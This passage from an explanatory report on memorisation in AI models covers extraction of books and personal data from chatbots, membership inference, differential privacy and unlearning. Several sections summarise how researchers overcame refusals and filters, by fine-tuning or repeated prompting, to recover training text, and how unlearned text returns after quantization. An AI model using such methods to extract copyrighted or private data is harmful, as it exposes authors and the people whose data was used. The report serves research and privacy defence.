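The table gives the percentage of each book recovered, for six of the twelve books that at least one system could continue.

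| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 3.9 |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

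(The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for the first row: 95.8, 76.8, 70.3 and 4.0 per cent. The word counts in its appendix support the lower ones.)

Of the 45 runs listed in the appendix, 34 recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. Courtney Milan's romance *The Duchess War* is in Books3, yet no system continued even its opening. But a small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 is about 3,700 words.

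The columns shouldn't be read as a ranking, and Ahmed and colleagues decline to make one. Each figure comes from a single run, with settings they adjusted separately for each system. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because of refusals, since it stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. The researchers got more text out of it when they supplied the first sentence of every chapter and kept trying. Results also depended on the interface, as the ChatGPT website produced the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they couldn't reliably get through OpenAI's interface for programmers.

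Much of the remaining output was new prose about the same characters and events. In *A Game of Thrones*, a shadow emerges "from the dark of the wood". GPT-4.1 wrote that it emerged "from the trees, tall and gaunt", and continued with its own version of the fight. This new prose doesn't count as recovered text, but it shows that the model had learned a lot about the scene.

The *Harry Potter* extraction run cost about $120 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $2.44 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Few people would pirate a novel this way because complete copies are already online.

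### After further training

In the plot-summary experiment described earlier, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to get past refusals and filters. They tested the models on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never produced more than 26 consecutive words from any of these books.

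The paper's headline figure counts matches as short as five words, so its breakdown by length is more useful. In the experiments where the training and test books had different authors, 77 per cent of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in runs of 50 words or more. All matches covered 48.5 per cent of the average book, so the runs of 50 words or more covered roughly 3 per cent of it.

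For a few books, the long runs covered far more. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6 per cent of *The Hunger Games* in runs of at least 50 words. Ahmed and colleagues had recovered 0.1 per cent of *The Hunger Games* from GPT-4.1. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but such a large gap illustrates that extraction figures from chatbots are minimums.

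The long runs do not form a readable copy. Cooper points out that Liu and colleagues generated about 100 times as much text for each book as the book contains, and only someone with the book could pick out the matching parts. He also criticises the paper for not reporting what the experiments cost.

Llama 3.1 405B provides a cleaner test of whether chatbot training removes memorised text, because Meta released the model both with and without that training. Liu and colleagues found that the original version reproduced a great deal of the books and the chatbot version very little. Fine-tuning the chatbot version on Haruki Murakami's novels brought most of the text back, including text from books by other authors. Murakami's novels could not have supplied the other authors' text, so it must have stayed in the weights after chatbot training.

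Liu and colleagues also looked for the source of the memorised text. About 90 per cent of the memorised runs longer than 150 words did not appear in two web collections containing more than 8 trillion tokens, while 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, another pirate library. This suggests that the models learned the passages from complete books rather than from quotations on websites. But the search required exact matches, so it would have missed web copies with different punctuation.

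The commercial systems in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer from these results how much text the leading models of late 2026 would yield.

### Personal details and pictures

Novels are convenient for testing because researchers know what text should come next. With personal data, they usually have to collect whatever the model outputs and then check whether it is real.

In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues overcame the safeguards on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages for about $200. The longest was just over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Of the outputs Nasr's group checked for personal information, 16.9 per cent contained real details such as telephone numbers and email addresses.

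Nasr's group didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a large collection of web text. The personal details they confirmed were therefore already on the web. This method could not have confirmed a detail from a private source, even if the model had reproduced it exactly. Their prompts were also unrelated to the text that came out, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could ask for a particular person's phone number and get it.

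Image generators can memorise pictures too. Also in 2023, Nicholas Carlini and another group of researchers tested Stable Diffusion on the 350,000 images most often repeated in its training data. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. An image generator starts from random noise and normally makes a different picture each time, so the researchers looked for captions that kept producing almost the same one. They compared those pictures with the training images and found 94 that the model had copied almost exactly, including photographs of real people.

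That is about one in 3,700 images, from a group chosen because the model was especially likely to have memorised them. The rate is presumably much lower for images that occur only once.

### Copying that nobody asked for

All of these researchers were trying to extract training data. Michael Aerni and colleagues (2025) instead gave popular chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and searched the web for matches to the answers. Up to 15 per cent of the chatbots' text consisted of passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared online, and in the worst cases the entire answer consisted of such passages.

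Fifty characters is about nine words, much less than the 50 tokens that most extraction studies require. A letter of complaint can easily contain a nine-word phrase that thousands of other people have written, so many of these matches may be stock phrases. Aerni and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing the chatbots' output with human writing on the same tasks, and the human writing overlapped with the web far less. But chatbots may write more conventionally than people do, so the difference doesn't measure how much they had memorised. The long matches are better evidence, and they show that a user can receive copied text without asking for it or knowing it is copied.

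The table below lists the main results together with the conclusions that they don't support.

| Model | Data | Method | Amount recovered | What the result does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | First *Harry Potter* book | Continuing from the opening words | Nearly all (99.2% match) | That most books can be recovered this way |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | Continuing from the first paragraph | None | That no passage of the book is in the weights |
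| Four production systems | First *Harry Potter* book | Repeated requests to continue; safeguards overcome in two systems | 3.9% to 92.3% | Which system has memorised the most |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | *Coraline* | Plot summaries, 100 outputs for each excerpt | 68.9%, in runs of 50 or more words | That a user could obtain a readable copy |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Web text, including personal details | Unrelated prompts; safeguards overcome | More than 10,000 passages | That an attacker can choose whose details appear |
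| Stable Diffusion | The 350,000 most repeated training images | 500 pictures from each caption | 94 images | How often the model copies rarer images |
| Popular chatbots | Text on the web | Everyday requests | Matches in up to 15% of output | That all the matching text was memorised |

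## Can one tell whether a given record was in the training data?

Most training passages can't be extracted from a model, but training may still have left a trace of them in its weights. Membership inference is a test for such a trace of a record someone already has, such as a document, a photograph or a row in a table. Researchers call records in the training data "members" and all others "non-members", and they call the test an "attack" regardless of who runs it.

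### From the loss threshold to reference models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought the idea to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They studied classifiers, programs that sort records into categories and give each category a probability. To find out how these probabilities differ between records that were in the training data and records that were not, they used data they had chosen themselves to train "shadow models" that imitated the target classifier. They then trained another program on the shadow models' outputs to recognise training records. Against models built from 10,000 shopping records, the median accuracy was 94 per cent for Google's commercial service and 74 per cent for Amazon's, where guessing would score 50. On a set of Texas hospital records, it was over 70 per cent.

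A simpler attack uses only the model's loss. The loss on a text is the average of −log(p) over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token, so a predictable text has a low loss. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so the attack flags every record whose loss is below a fixed threshold as part of the training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) finds that overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data of the same kind, is enough on its own to make membership detectable.

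A fixed loss threshold works poorly when records differ in difficulty. An appointment notice full of stock phrases has a low loss even if the model has never seen it, and an odd poem may have a high loss even if the model trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, demonstrated the problem on an image classifier trained on half of a set of 50,000 pictures. The attack was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time on the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss, which it most confidently flagged as training data. Its accuracy came from pictures with a high loss, which were reliably absent from the training data.

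Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, compares each record only with itself:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the record and half do not.
2. Score the record with every reference model, using a rescaled version of the loss.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record, and another to the rest.
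4. Score the record with the target model, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

A ratio of 10 means that the target's score is ten times as likely if the record was in its training data as if it was not. With 256 reference models, LiRA identified 8.4 per cent of the members in the picture test while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the non-members. At the same false-positive rate, the loss threshold identified none. But hardly anyone can afford to train hundreds of reference models when the target is a large language model.

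### What a good score means

Researchers usually summarise an attack by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of members correctly flagged against the share of non-members wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores in the table of Hubble results are AUCs.

An attack's average accuracy can hide what matters for privacy. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time about anyone. Both have the same accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely and the second is useless. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members correctly identified, at a low false-positive rate such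 as 0.1 per cent. Studies of language models often use 1 per cent.

Neither rate is the probability that a flagged record was in the training data. That also depends on how many of the tested records were members to begin with. Suppose a test catches 5 per cent of members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members, and someone runs it on 10,000 records:

| Members among the 10,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
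|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| 100 | 5 | 99 | 5% |

Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's flags, which had almost always been correct, became much less reliable when members were realistically rare and models were trained to avoid overfitting. Its scores were still useful for ranking records by how likely they were to be members.

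With a test this weak, the lack of a flag is very little evidence that a record was not in the training data. In the second row, 9.6 per cent of unflagged records are members, compared with 10 per cent of all records.

An auditor with a long list of documents can limit the expected share of flagged documents that were not in the training data, instead of limiting the false-positive rate for each document. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this problem from judging a single document and from judging whether a developer used a collection at all.

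### Attacks that did not need the model

Early results on language models looked impressive. One popular test set, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members, so it could be used to test any model trained between those dates. The best published attack identified 43.2 per cent of members at a 5 per cent false-positive rate.

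Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, sorted the same articles without using a language model. A program that used only the latest date mentioned in each article identified 52.3 per cent of members. A classifier that used only the words each article contained identified 94.7 per cent. The published attack may have been relying on the same differences in date and vocabulary, and less effectively, so its success was not evidence that the models had leaked anything.

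Das and colleagues beat the best reported attack in this way on all eight test sets they tried, including some whose creators had worked hard to match the two groups. In one set, the two groups were scientific papers posted in February 2023 and papers posted in March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a piece of formatting code from a conference with a March deadline.

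Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much a difference in dates between members and non-members affects the results. They ran five attacks on Pythia 12B. When members and non-members came from the same snapshot of Wikipedia, the best AUC was 0.579. When they replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the same attack on the same model reached 0.796. Across Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and seven kinds of text, no attack got above 0.6 without a difference in dates, except on computer code.

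Researchers give two reasons why it is hard to tell whether a given text was in a language model's training data. The model trains on most of its enormous training set only about once, so each text changes the weights only slightly. Texts outside the training set also overlap with texts in it. In Wikipedia articles that Pythia had not trained on, over 30 per cent of the seven-word runs also occurred somewhere in its training data.

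The overlap makes it hard to say what should count as a member. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each training text with a random one, and set the threshold so that an attack flagged 10 per cent of real non-members. The attack flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the altered texts, although they were nearly identical to the originals. A random token is very improbable, which may explain much of the drop. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found the opposite error in other machine-learning models, where attacks often flagged non-members that closely resembled a member. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test in court and a company responding by showing how often the test flags similar records that the company never used.

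### Fairer tests on language models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, built matched groups of members and non-members from an ordinary training run. Developers shuffle the training data before they start, and some publish both the order and copies of the model saved along the way. Wang and colleagues took a copy of each Pythia model saved two-thirds of the way through training, before the first pass over the data was complete. Passages already used in training were members, and passages not yet used were non-members. Classifiers given only the text could not tell the groups apart.

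Six published attacks, tested on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, had AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance. The standard error was about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a very small effect. It left out LiRA, which would have taken too much compute.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with up to a billion parameters, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target. The attack worked, but only moderately well. For models trained in the usual way, with a single pass over the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Longer training made the attack more effective, and the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797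 over ten passes.

LiRA was often wrong even about the texts it rated most likely to be in a model's training data. Of the 1,000 texts it rated highest for one model, 713 were in the training data. Picking 1,000 texts at random would have found about 500, because half of all the candidates were in the training data. If only a tenth had been, about 22 per cent of the texts flagged at the same threshold would have been in the training data.

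LiRA estimates what the model would have been like without the record. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used an actual model trained without the documents they were testing. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data, its order and the saved copies for its model OLMo 2 1B. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its training, swapping in new documents at chosen points. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair to insert. The institute's original model had seen the same data in the same order except for the swaps, so it was a nearly perfect reference.

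With this reference, the AUC for documents inserted once was 0.767. In Hubble, a test without a reference model had found no clear sign that an 8B model had seen book extracts once, so differences in difficulty between texts may have hidden part of the trace. But comparison with the reference caught only 3.8 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. A refined score caught 8.8 per cent, and 31.4 per cent with a separate threshold for each source, but the researchers had planned neither analysis in advance. Attacks without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance.

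Repetition made detection much easier. For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the test began to detect most of the inserted papers somewhere between four and eight copies.

The experiment also showed that comparing two models can mislead someone trying to tell whether a single document was in the training data. Adding some scientific papers to the training data made the model better at predicting other papers that were not in it. The average log-probability per token rose by 0.042 for these unseen papers, nearly twice the 0.023 that a paper gained from its own inclusion. A researcher who knew only that a new model predicted her paper better than the old one could easily conclude that the developer had trained on it, even if the developer had trained only on similar papers.

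Some kinds of data are easier to detect than others. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members by wording, and where possible by date and quality, across nine kinds of text from OLMo 2's training. The best of 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, and curated mathematics problems were by far the easiest to detect. Part of the 0.68 may come from removing candidate non-members that overlapped too much with the training data, since a similar step in experiments by Duan and colleagues raised the scores considerably. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, more than the 0.18 by which the best attack beat chance on average.

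Results for commercial systems need the same scrutiny, since outsiders can't take non-members from the developer's own data. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reports identifying 42 per cent of members at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, without access to the models' token probabilities. The strength of this evidence depends on how well a classifier that saw only the texts could separate the same members from non-members.

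### Fine-tuned models

Membership is much easier to detect for fine-tuning data, for the same reasons that fine-tuned models memorise more. The attacker can also often use the original model, which was not trained on the fine-tuning data, as a good reference. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compared the two models on short runs of tokens and counted the runs that favoured membership. They did not use a simple average because fine-tuning on medical notes, for example, makes medical terms far more probable in every note, including those the model was not trained on, and a few such terms can dominate the average. Across eleven datasets, their average AUC was 0.839. They identified 14.6 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, compared with 5.2 per cent for the best earlier attack.

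An attacker may not need the model's probabilities. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models, including GPT-4o, on recent news, fiction, film data and artificial medical records. They turned each record into four multiple-choice questions and counted the record as training data if the model answered at least two correctly. The average AUC was 0.873. But with four options per question, a model that guessed at random would pass 26 per cent of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence that a record was in the training data.

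### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper that wants to know whether a developer trained on its archive can pool evidence from many articles, even if no single article provides enough to tell. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models, but only when many documents are tested together. The usual procedure, known as dataset inference, computes several membership scores for each document in the suspect collection and in a comparison set that the model can't have seen. A statistical test then checks whether the suspect collection scores higher overall.

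Banaei and colleagues report how many matched pairs of documents they needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They needed 13 pairs with their near-perfect reference, 14 with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only the published copy of the model from before the final stage of training, which anyone can download.

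The difficulty is finding the comparison set. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns that the test can give a false positive if the two sets differ in some way other than whether they were in the training data. For example, a newspaper could offer articles it never published, but editors reject articles for reasons that may also affect how predictable the text is. A negative result doesn't prove that the developer left the records out of training, and *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) treats it as inconclusive.

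Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that the problem rules out ordinary membership inference as proof in a lawsuit. Convincing proof requires a known false-positive rate, which is how often the test would flag this data if the model had not trained on it. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model without the data, which an outsider can't do. The randomised experiments above avoid the problem only because the researchers controlled the training.

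An author can prepare a test in advance by planting a canary, a random string like the planted numbers in *The Secret Sharer*. Suppose she writes 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it on her website. If that string was not in a later model's training data, the chance that the model gives it a higher probability than all the other 999 is one in 1,000, whatever else the data contains. But she has to plant the string before the developer collects the page and keep the others private. For work that is already online, Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as sound evidence.

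### Detecting a record is not recovering it

A valid extraction implies that the text, or a close variant, was in the training data, but a text can be in the training data without being practical to extract. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly ranked among the most likely to be in the training data, and none could be extracted with a meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

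In the OLMo 2 experiment, training once on a document raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 0.022, or about 0.03 bits per token. Ordinary prose takes roughly 4 bits per token to specify, so the model had stored less than 1 per cent of what it would need to reproduce the document. This increase makes a 50-token passage about three times as probable. Over a whole document, comparison with a good reference model can sometimes reveal the difference. But a passage whose probability rises from 10⁻²¹ to 3 × 10⁻²¹ is still too improbable for anyone ever to see the model produce it.

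An attacker who succeeds at membership inference learns only whether a text they already had was in the training data, whereas extraction can give them training text they did not have.

### When a yes or no is the secret

Whether a public web page was in the training data may matter only to its copyright owner, but finding out that a hospital letter like the one described earlier was in the data can reveal that someone was a patient, and sometimes more. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the records of patients with a particular disease, perhaps to work out the right dose of a medicine. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data learns that the person has the disease.

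Learning that a record was in the training data can reveal a fact that the record doesn't mention. Suppose a clinic trains a model on its patients' ages, weights, blood results and other medicines. An insurer might already hold the same details about a customer from unrelated claims. If it could establish that her record was in the clinic's data, it would learn that she was a patient there, even if it learned nothing else about her from the model.

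Shokri and colleagues distinguish membership inference from learning about people in general. If a model has learned that heavier patients need a larger dose, anyone can apply that to a heavy patient whose record was not in the training data. Removing one person's record would hardly change such a finding. Membership inference concerns what the model reveals about a person because their record was used, and differential privacy is designed to limit that kind of disclosure.

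It may be especially easy to tell whether a record was used to train a medical model. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that hospitals often train models on data from small groups of patients, which tends to produce more memorisation than training on millions of records.

A weak test can also do harm if someone acts on it. Suppose the insurer has 100,000 customers, 100 of whom attend the clinic. The test from the table catches 5 per cent of members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members. Using it, the insurer would correctly identify five patients and wrongly suspect 999 other customers of having the disease.

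## Can memorised data be kept out of weights or removed from them?

If the hospital had left the woman's letter out of its training data, the letter could not have influenced the weights, and any test that flagged it would be wrong. Leaving data out is the surest measure, but the developer has to do it before training. Later measures either limit how much of a record the weights can hold or try to undo the effects of training on it.

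### Leaving data out

Unlike a weights file, a training collection can work like a database, so a developer can find a document and delete it. Researchers call deleting the data and training a new model from scratch the "gold standard" of removal (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2024). Retraining is often too expensive for a large model, especially if deletion requests keep arriving.

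Developers can use less compute by organising training so that only part of it has to be repeated, for instance by training separate components on separate shares of the data. This gives the same assurance as full retraining, but developers have to plan for it before training and, as Bogen and colleagues point out, can't apply it afterwards to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

A developer can exclude only the documents it finds. If a colleague's reply quotes the woman's letter, deleting the letter leaves the quotation in the data, just as deduplication can leave near-copies.

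A model can also produce something that resembles a deleted record without having trained on it. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, left copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse out of its training data, but the model can still draw him because he appears in personal photographs it trained on. A medical model might infer a woman's illness from her age, her address and the records of similar patients, even if the developer had deleted her record.

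### Differential privacy

Differential privacy allows a record to stay in the training data and limits how much difference it can make. Suppose the hospital could train its model twice, once with the letter and once without. Training involves chance, so each dataset could lead to many different models. Training is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by one record and any set S of possible models,

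Pr(model is in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model is in S, without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stricter limit, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions.

Now let S be all the models on which some membership test would flag the letter. The probability on the left becomes the test's true-positive rate, and the one on the right becomes its false-positive rate:

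true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If δ is negligible, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members can catch at most 7.4 per cent of members. This limit holds for every possible test and every record, however unusual.

The limit is looser at higher false-positive rates. With ε = 2, a test that wrongly flags 12 per cent of non-members could in principle identify 88 per cent of members. Real attacks on large models often do much worse even without differential privacy, as in the OLMo 2 experiment with documents inserted only once. For a document that appears once in a huge corpus, the main benefit of differential privacy may therefore be the guaranteed limit on how well any attack can work.

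Differential privacy also limits extraction. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that the limit depends on how easily someone could have guessed the secret without the record. An attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a random nine-digit number, like those planted in *The Secret Sharer*, at the first attempt. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, access to the model can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a billion. But if the secret is a diagnosis that the attacker would guess correctly half the time, the same guarantee allows a success rate of up to 93 per cent. Differential privacy therefore protects long, unpredictable strings much better than facts with only a few possible values.

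### Clipping and noise

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how each training step adjusts the weights:

1. **Clipping:** the program works out separately how each record would adjust the weights, and shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size.
2. **Noise:** it adds the clipped adjustments together, adds random noise in proportion to that fixed size, and uses the result to update the weights.

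Clipping limits what one record can contribute, and the noise makes that contribution hard to detect. If thousands of records adjust a weight in the same direction, their adjustments add up while the noise stays the same size, so the model can still learn grammar and widely repeated facts. This works best when each training step uses a very large number of records.

When Google released the 1-billion-parameter VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that each training step used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, drawn from a collection of 13 trillion tokens. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

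To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples. It never produced the next 50 tokens, either exactly or with up to 10 per cent of them edited. Every earlier Gemma model they tested, all trained without differential privacy, reproduced some of its training data. If the samples were random, finding no matches in a million would put the true rate very probably below three in a million for this kind of prompt. VaultGemma is also worse at predicting text in general, so it would reproduce less training data even without the privacy guarantee.

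### What the guarantee protects

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a single 1,024-token sequence, not to a person or a book. The first *Harry Potter* novel, at about 100,000 tokens, would fill about 98 sequences, each counted separately. Repeated copies of a sequence also count separately, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources contributed each document fewer than three times.

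Copies weaken the guarantee quickly. To compare a model trained on two copies of a sequence with one trained on none, we have to remove one copy and then the other, and apply the limit each time. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent then allows a true-positive rate of 7.4 per cent after the first step and 55 per cent after the second. Che and colleagues use this step-by-step rule for repeated records, and with ε = 2 and a negligible δ it gives these limits:

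| Copies of the sequence | Most members a test could catch, at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 7 | over 99.9% |

These are worst cases, and a real test might catch far fewer. But the guarantee rules out almost nothing for a famous novel with hundreds of copies on the web, so any evidence that VaultGemma hasn't memorised such a book has to come from extraction tests. The hospital could solve this by treating everything about one patient as a single record, so that the guarantee covers her however many letters she wrote.

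A developer can also apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which takes much less compute. This protects the fine-tuning data, but not text the model had already memorised.

### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. It answered 11 per cent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40 per cent for the other model, and 52 per cent of easy school science questions, compared with 71 per cent. Sinha and colleagues say it is about as useful as ordinary models from around five years earlier. VaultGemma does better than a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on the trivia questions but worse at choosing a sensible ending for a short passage.

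Differentially private training can make a model less accurate on facts because it treats a fact that appears in one document the same way as a private detail that appears in one document. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then gave it article titles and checked the claims in the articles it wrote. On recent AI topics, 32.9 per cent of its claims were correct before any fine-tuning. The figure was 37.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent after differentially private fine-tuning with ε = 16, and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain in accuracy on these topics.

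The private models in this study made more false statements, though in principle they could have left out the facts they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues also varied how often a fact appeared in the data, and found that a private model learned it only if it recurred several times. That would be a serious problem for learning about the rare disease mentioned earlier, whose name appears on only one page.

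### Unlearning

Once a model has been trained, a developer may try to make it forget certain data by adjusting its weights. Researchers took up this problem partly because of European rules on erasing personal data. A common approach is to train the model a little further to minimise

L(retain) − λ × L(forget)

where L(retain) is the model's loss on text it should keep, L(forget) is its loss on text it should forget, and λ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, the extra training makes the text to be forgotten less probable instead of more probable.

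Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, tested such methods on a Llama 2 model trained on BBC News articles. One version, which did nothing to protect other knowledge, reduced the model's score to zero on both the unwanted articles and those it was supposed to keep. Gentler versions left the model with higher scores on both sets.

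They then rounded the weights to 4 bits each, a routine step that lets a model run on cheaper hardware. The unlearned models had on average about 13 per cent of the original model's knowledge of the unwanted BBC articles before rounding and about 54 per cent after it. For one unlearning method, the score for word-for-word reproduction rose from 0.3 to 33.2 out of 100. Rounding adds no information about the articles, so that information must still have been in the weights.

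One explanation is that unlearning often changes each weight so little that rounding can erase the change. If a weight moves from 0.512 to 0.498, for example, both values become 0.5 when rounded to the nearest tenth. Wang and colleagues add that unlearning tends to find settings that can stop working after even a small shift in the weights. Their method, which simulates rounding during unlearning, reduced the score from 33.2 to 21.8.

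Rounding a model's weights doesn't always bring back unlearned information. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose effects largely survived rounding to 8 and 4 bits. One of its main tests measured whether models could still use hazardous knowledge, not whether they could recite a particular passage.

Further training can also bring text back. Che and colleagues cite two studies in which a little fine-tuning on loosely related public text restored passages that unlearned models had stopped producing. Similarly, a chatbot that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on Murakami's novels began to reproduce other authors' books. The Murakami result is easier to interpret, because in the unlearning studies the related text might itself have supplied part of a missing passage. Giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen the passage would show how much the related text supplied.

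A different prompt can sometimes recover text that a model seemed to have unlearned. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) applied three unlearning methods to passages that a small GPT-Neo model had memorised. They then tried about a thousand variants of each original prompt, some shorter or longer and some with a word replaced. For two of the methods, the share of passages they could extract in full rose from 22 to 56 per cent, though the longer prompts made the task easier by including up to 20 tokens of the text being tested. The third method resisted extraction better but often made the model repeat itself.

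### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" covers two goals. Removal means that a record no longer influences the weights, and suppression means that the model is less likely to output certain content. Most unlearning methods for language models only suppress content. Researchers usually test these methods by prompting the model and checking its output, but such tests are weak evidence of removal, as the rounding results show.

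Even after complete removal, a model could still produce similar content, as CommonCanvas's pictures of Mickey Mouse show. Either kind of change can also unintentionally damage other abilities. Bogen and colleagues, who include Google DeepMind and Microsoft researchers and several law professors, doubt that unlearning will ever be enough for full legal compliance, but they think it can help.

The simplest form of suppression is an output filter, which leaves the weights unchanged. If it blocks only exact matches, slightly altered copies can get past it, as when Copilot produced a French version of the *Quake* function.

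To block pictures of Spider-Man, a filter that looks for more than exact matches has to recognise him, so its developer will probably have trained it on pictures of him. A company that removed every trace of Spider-Man from its image generator would still have information about him in its filter.

Suppression can still be useful. If a hospital's chatbot runs only on the hospital's own computers, a good filter may prevent nearly all accidental disclosures. But the filter offers no protection once someone has a copy of the weights and can run them without it.

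### Does memorised text have a location?

Removal would be much easier if each memorised passage occupied its own small group of weights. Huang and colleagues tested this by making pairs of Pythia models. Both models in a pair continued training from the same starting point on almost the same data, but only one received a set of new passages, repeated until it had memorised them.

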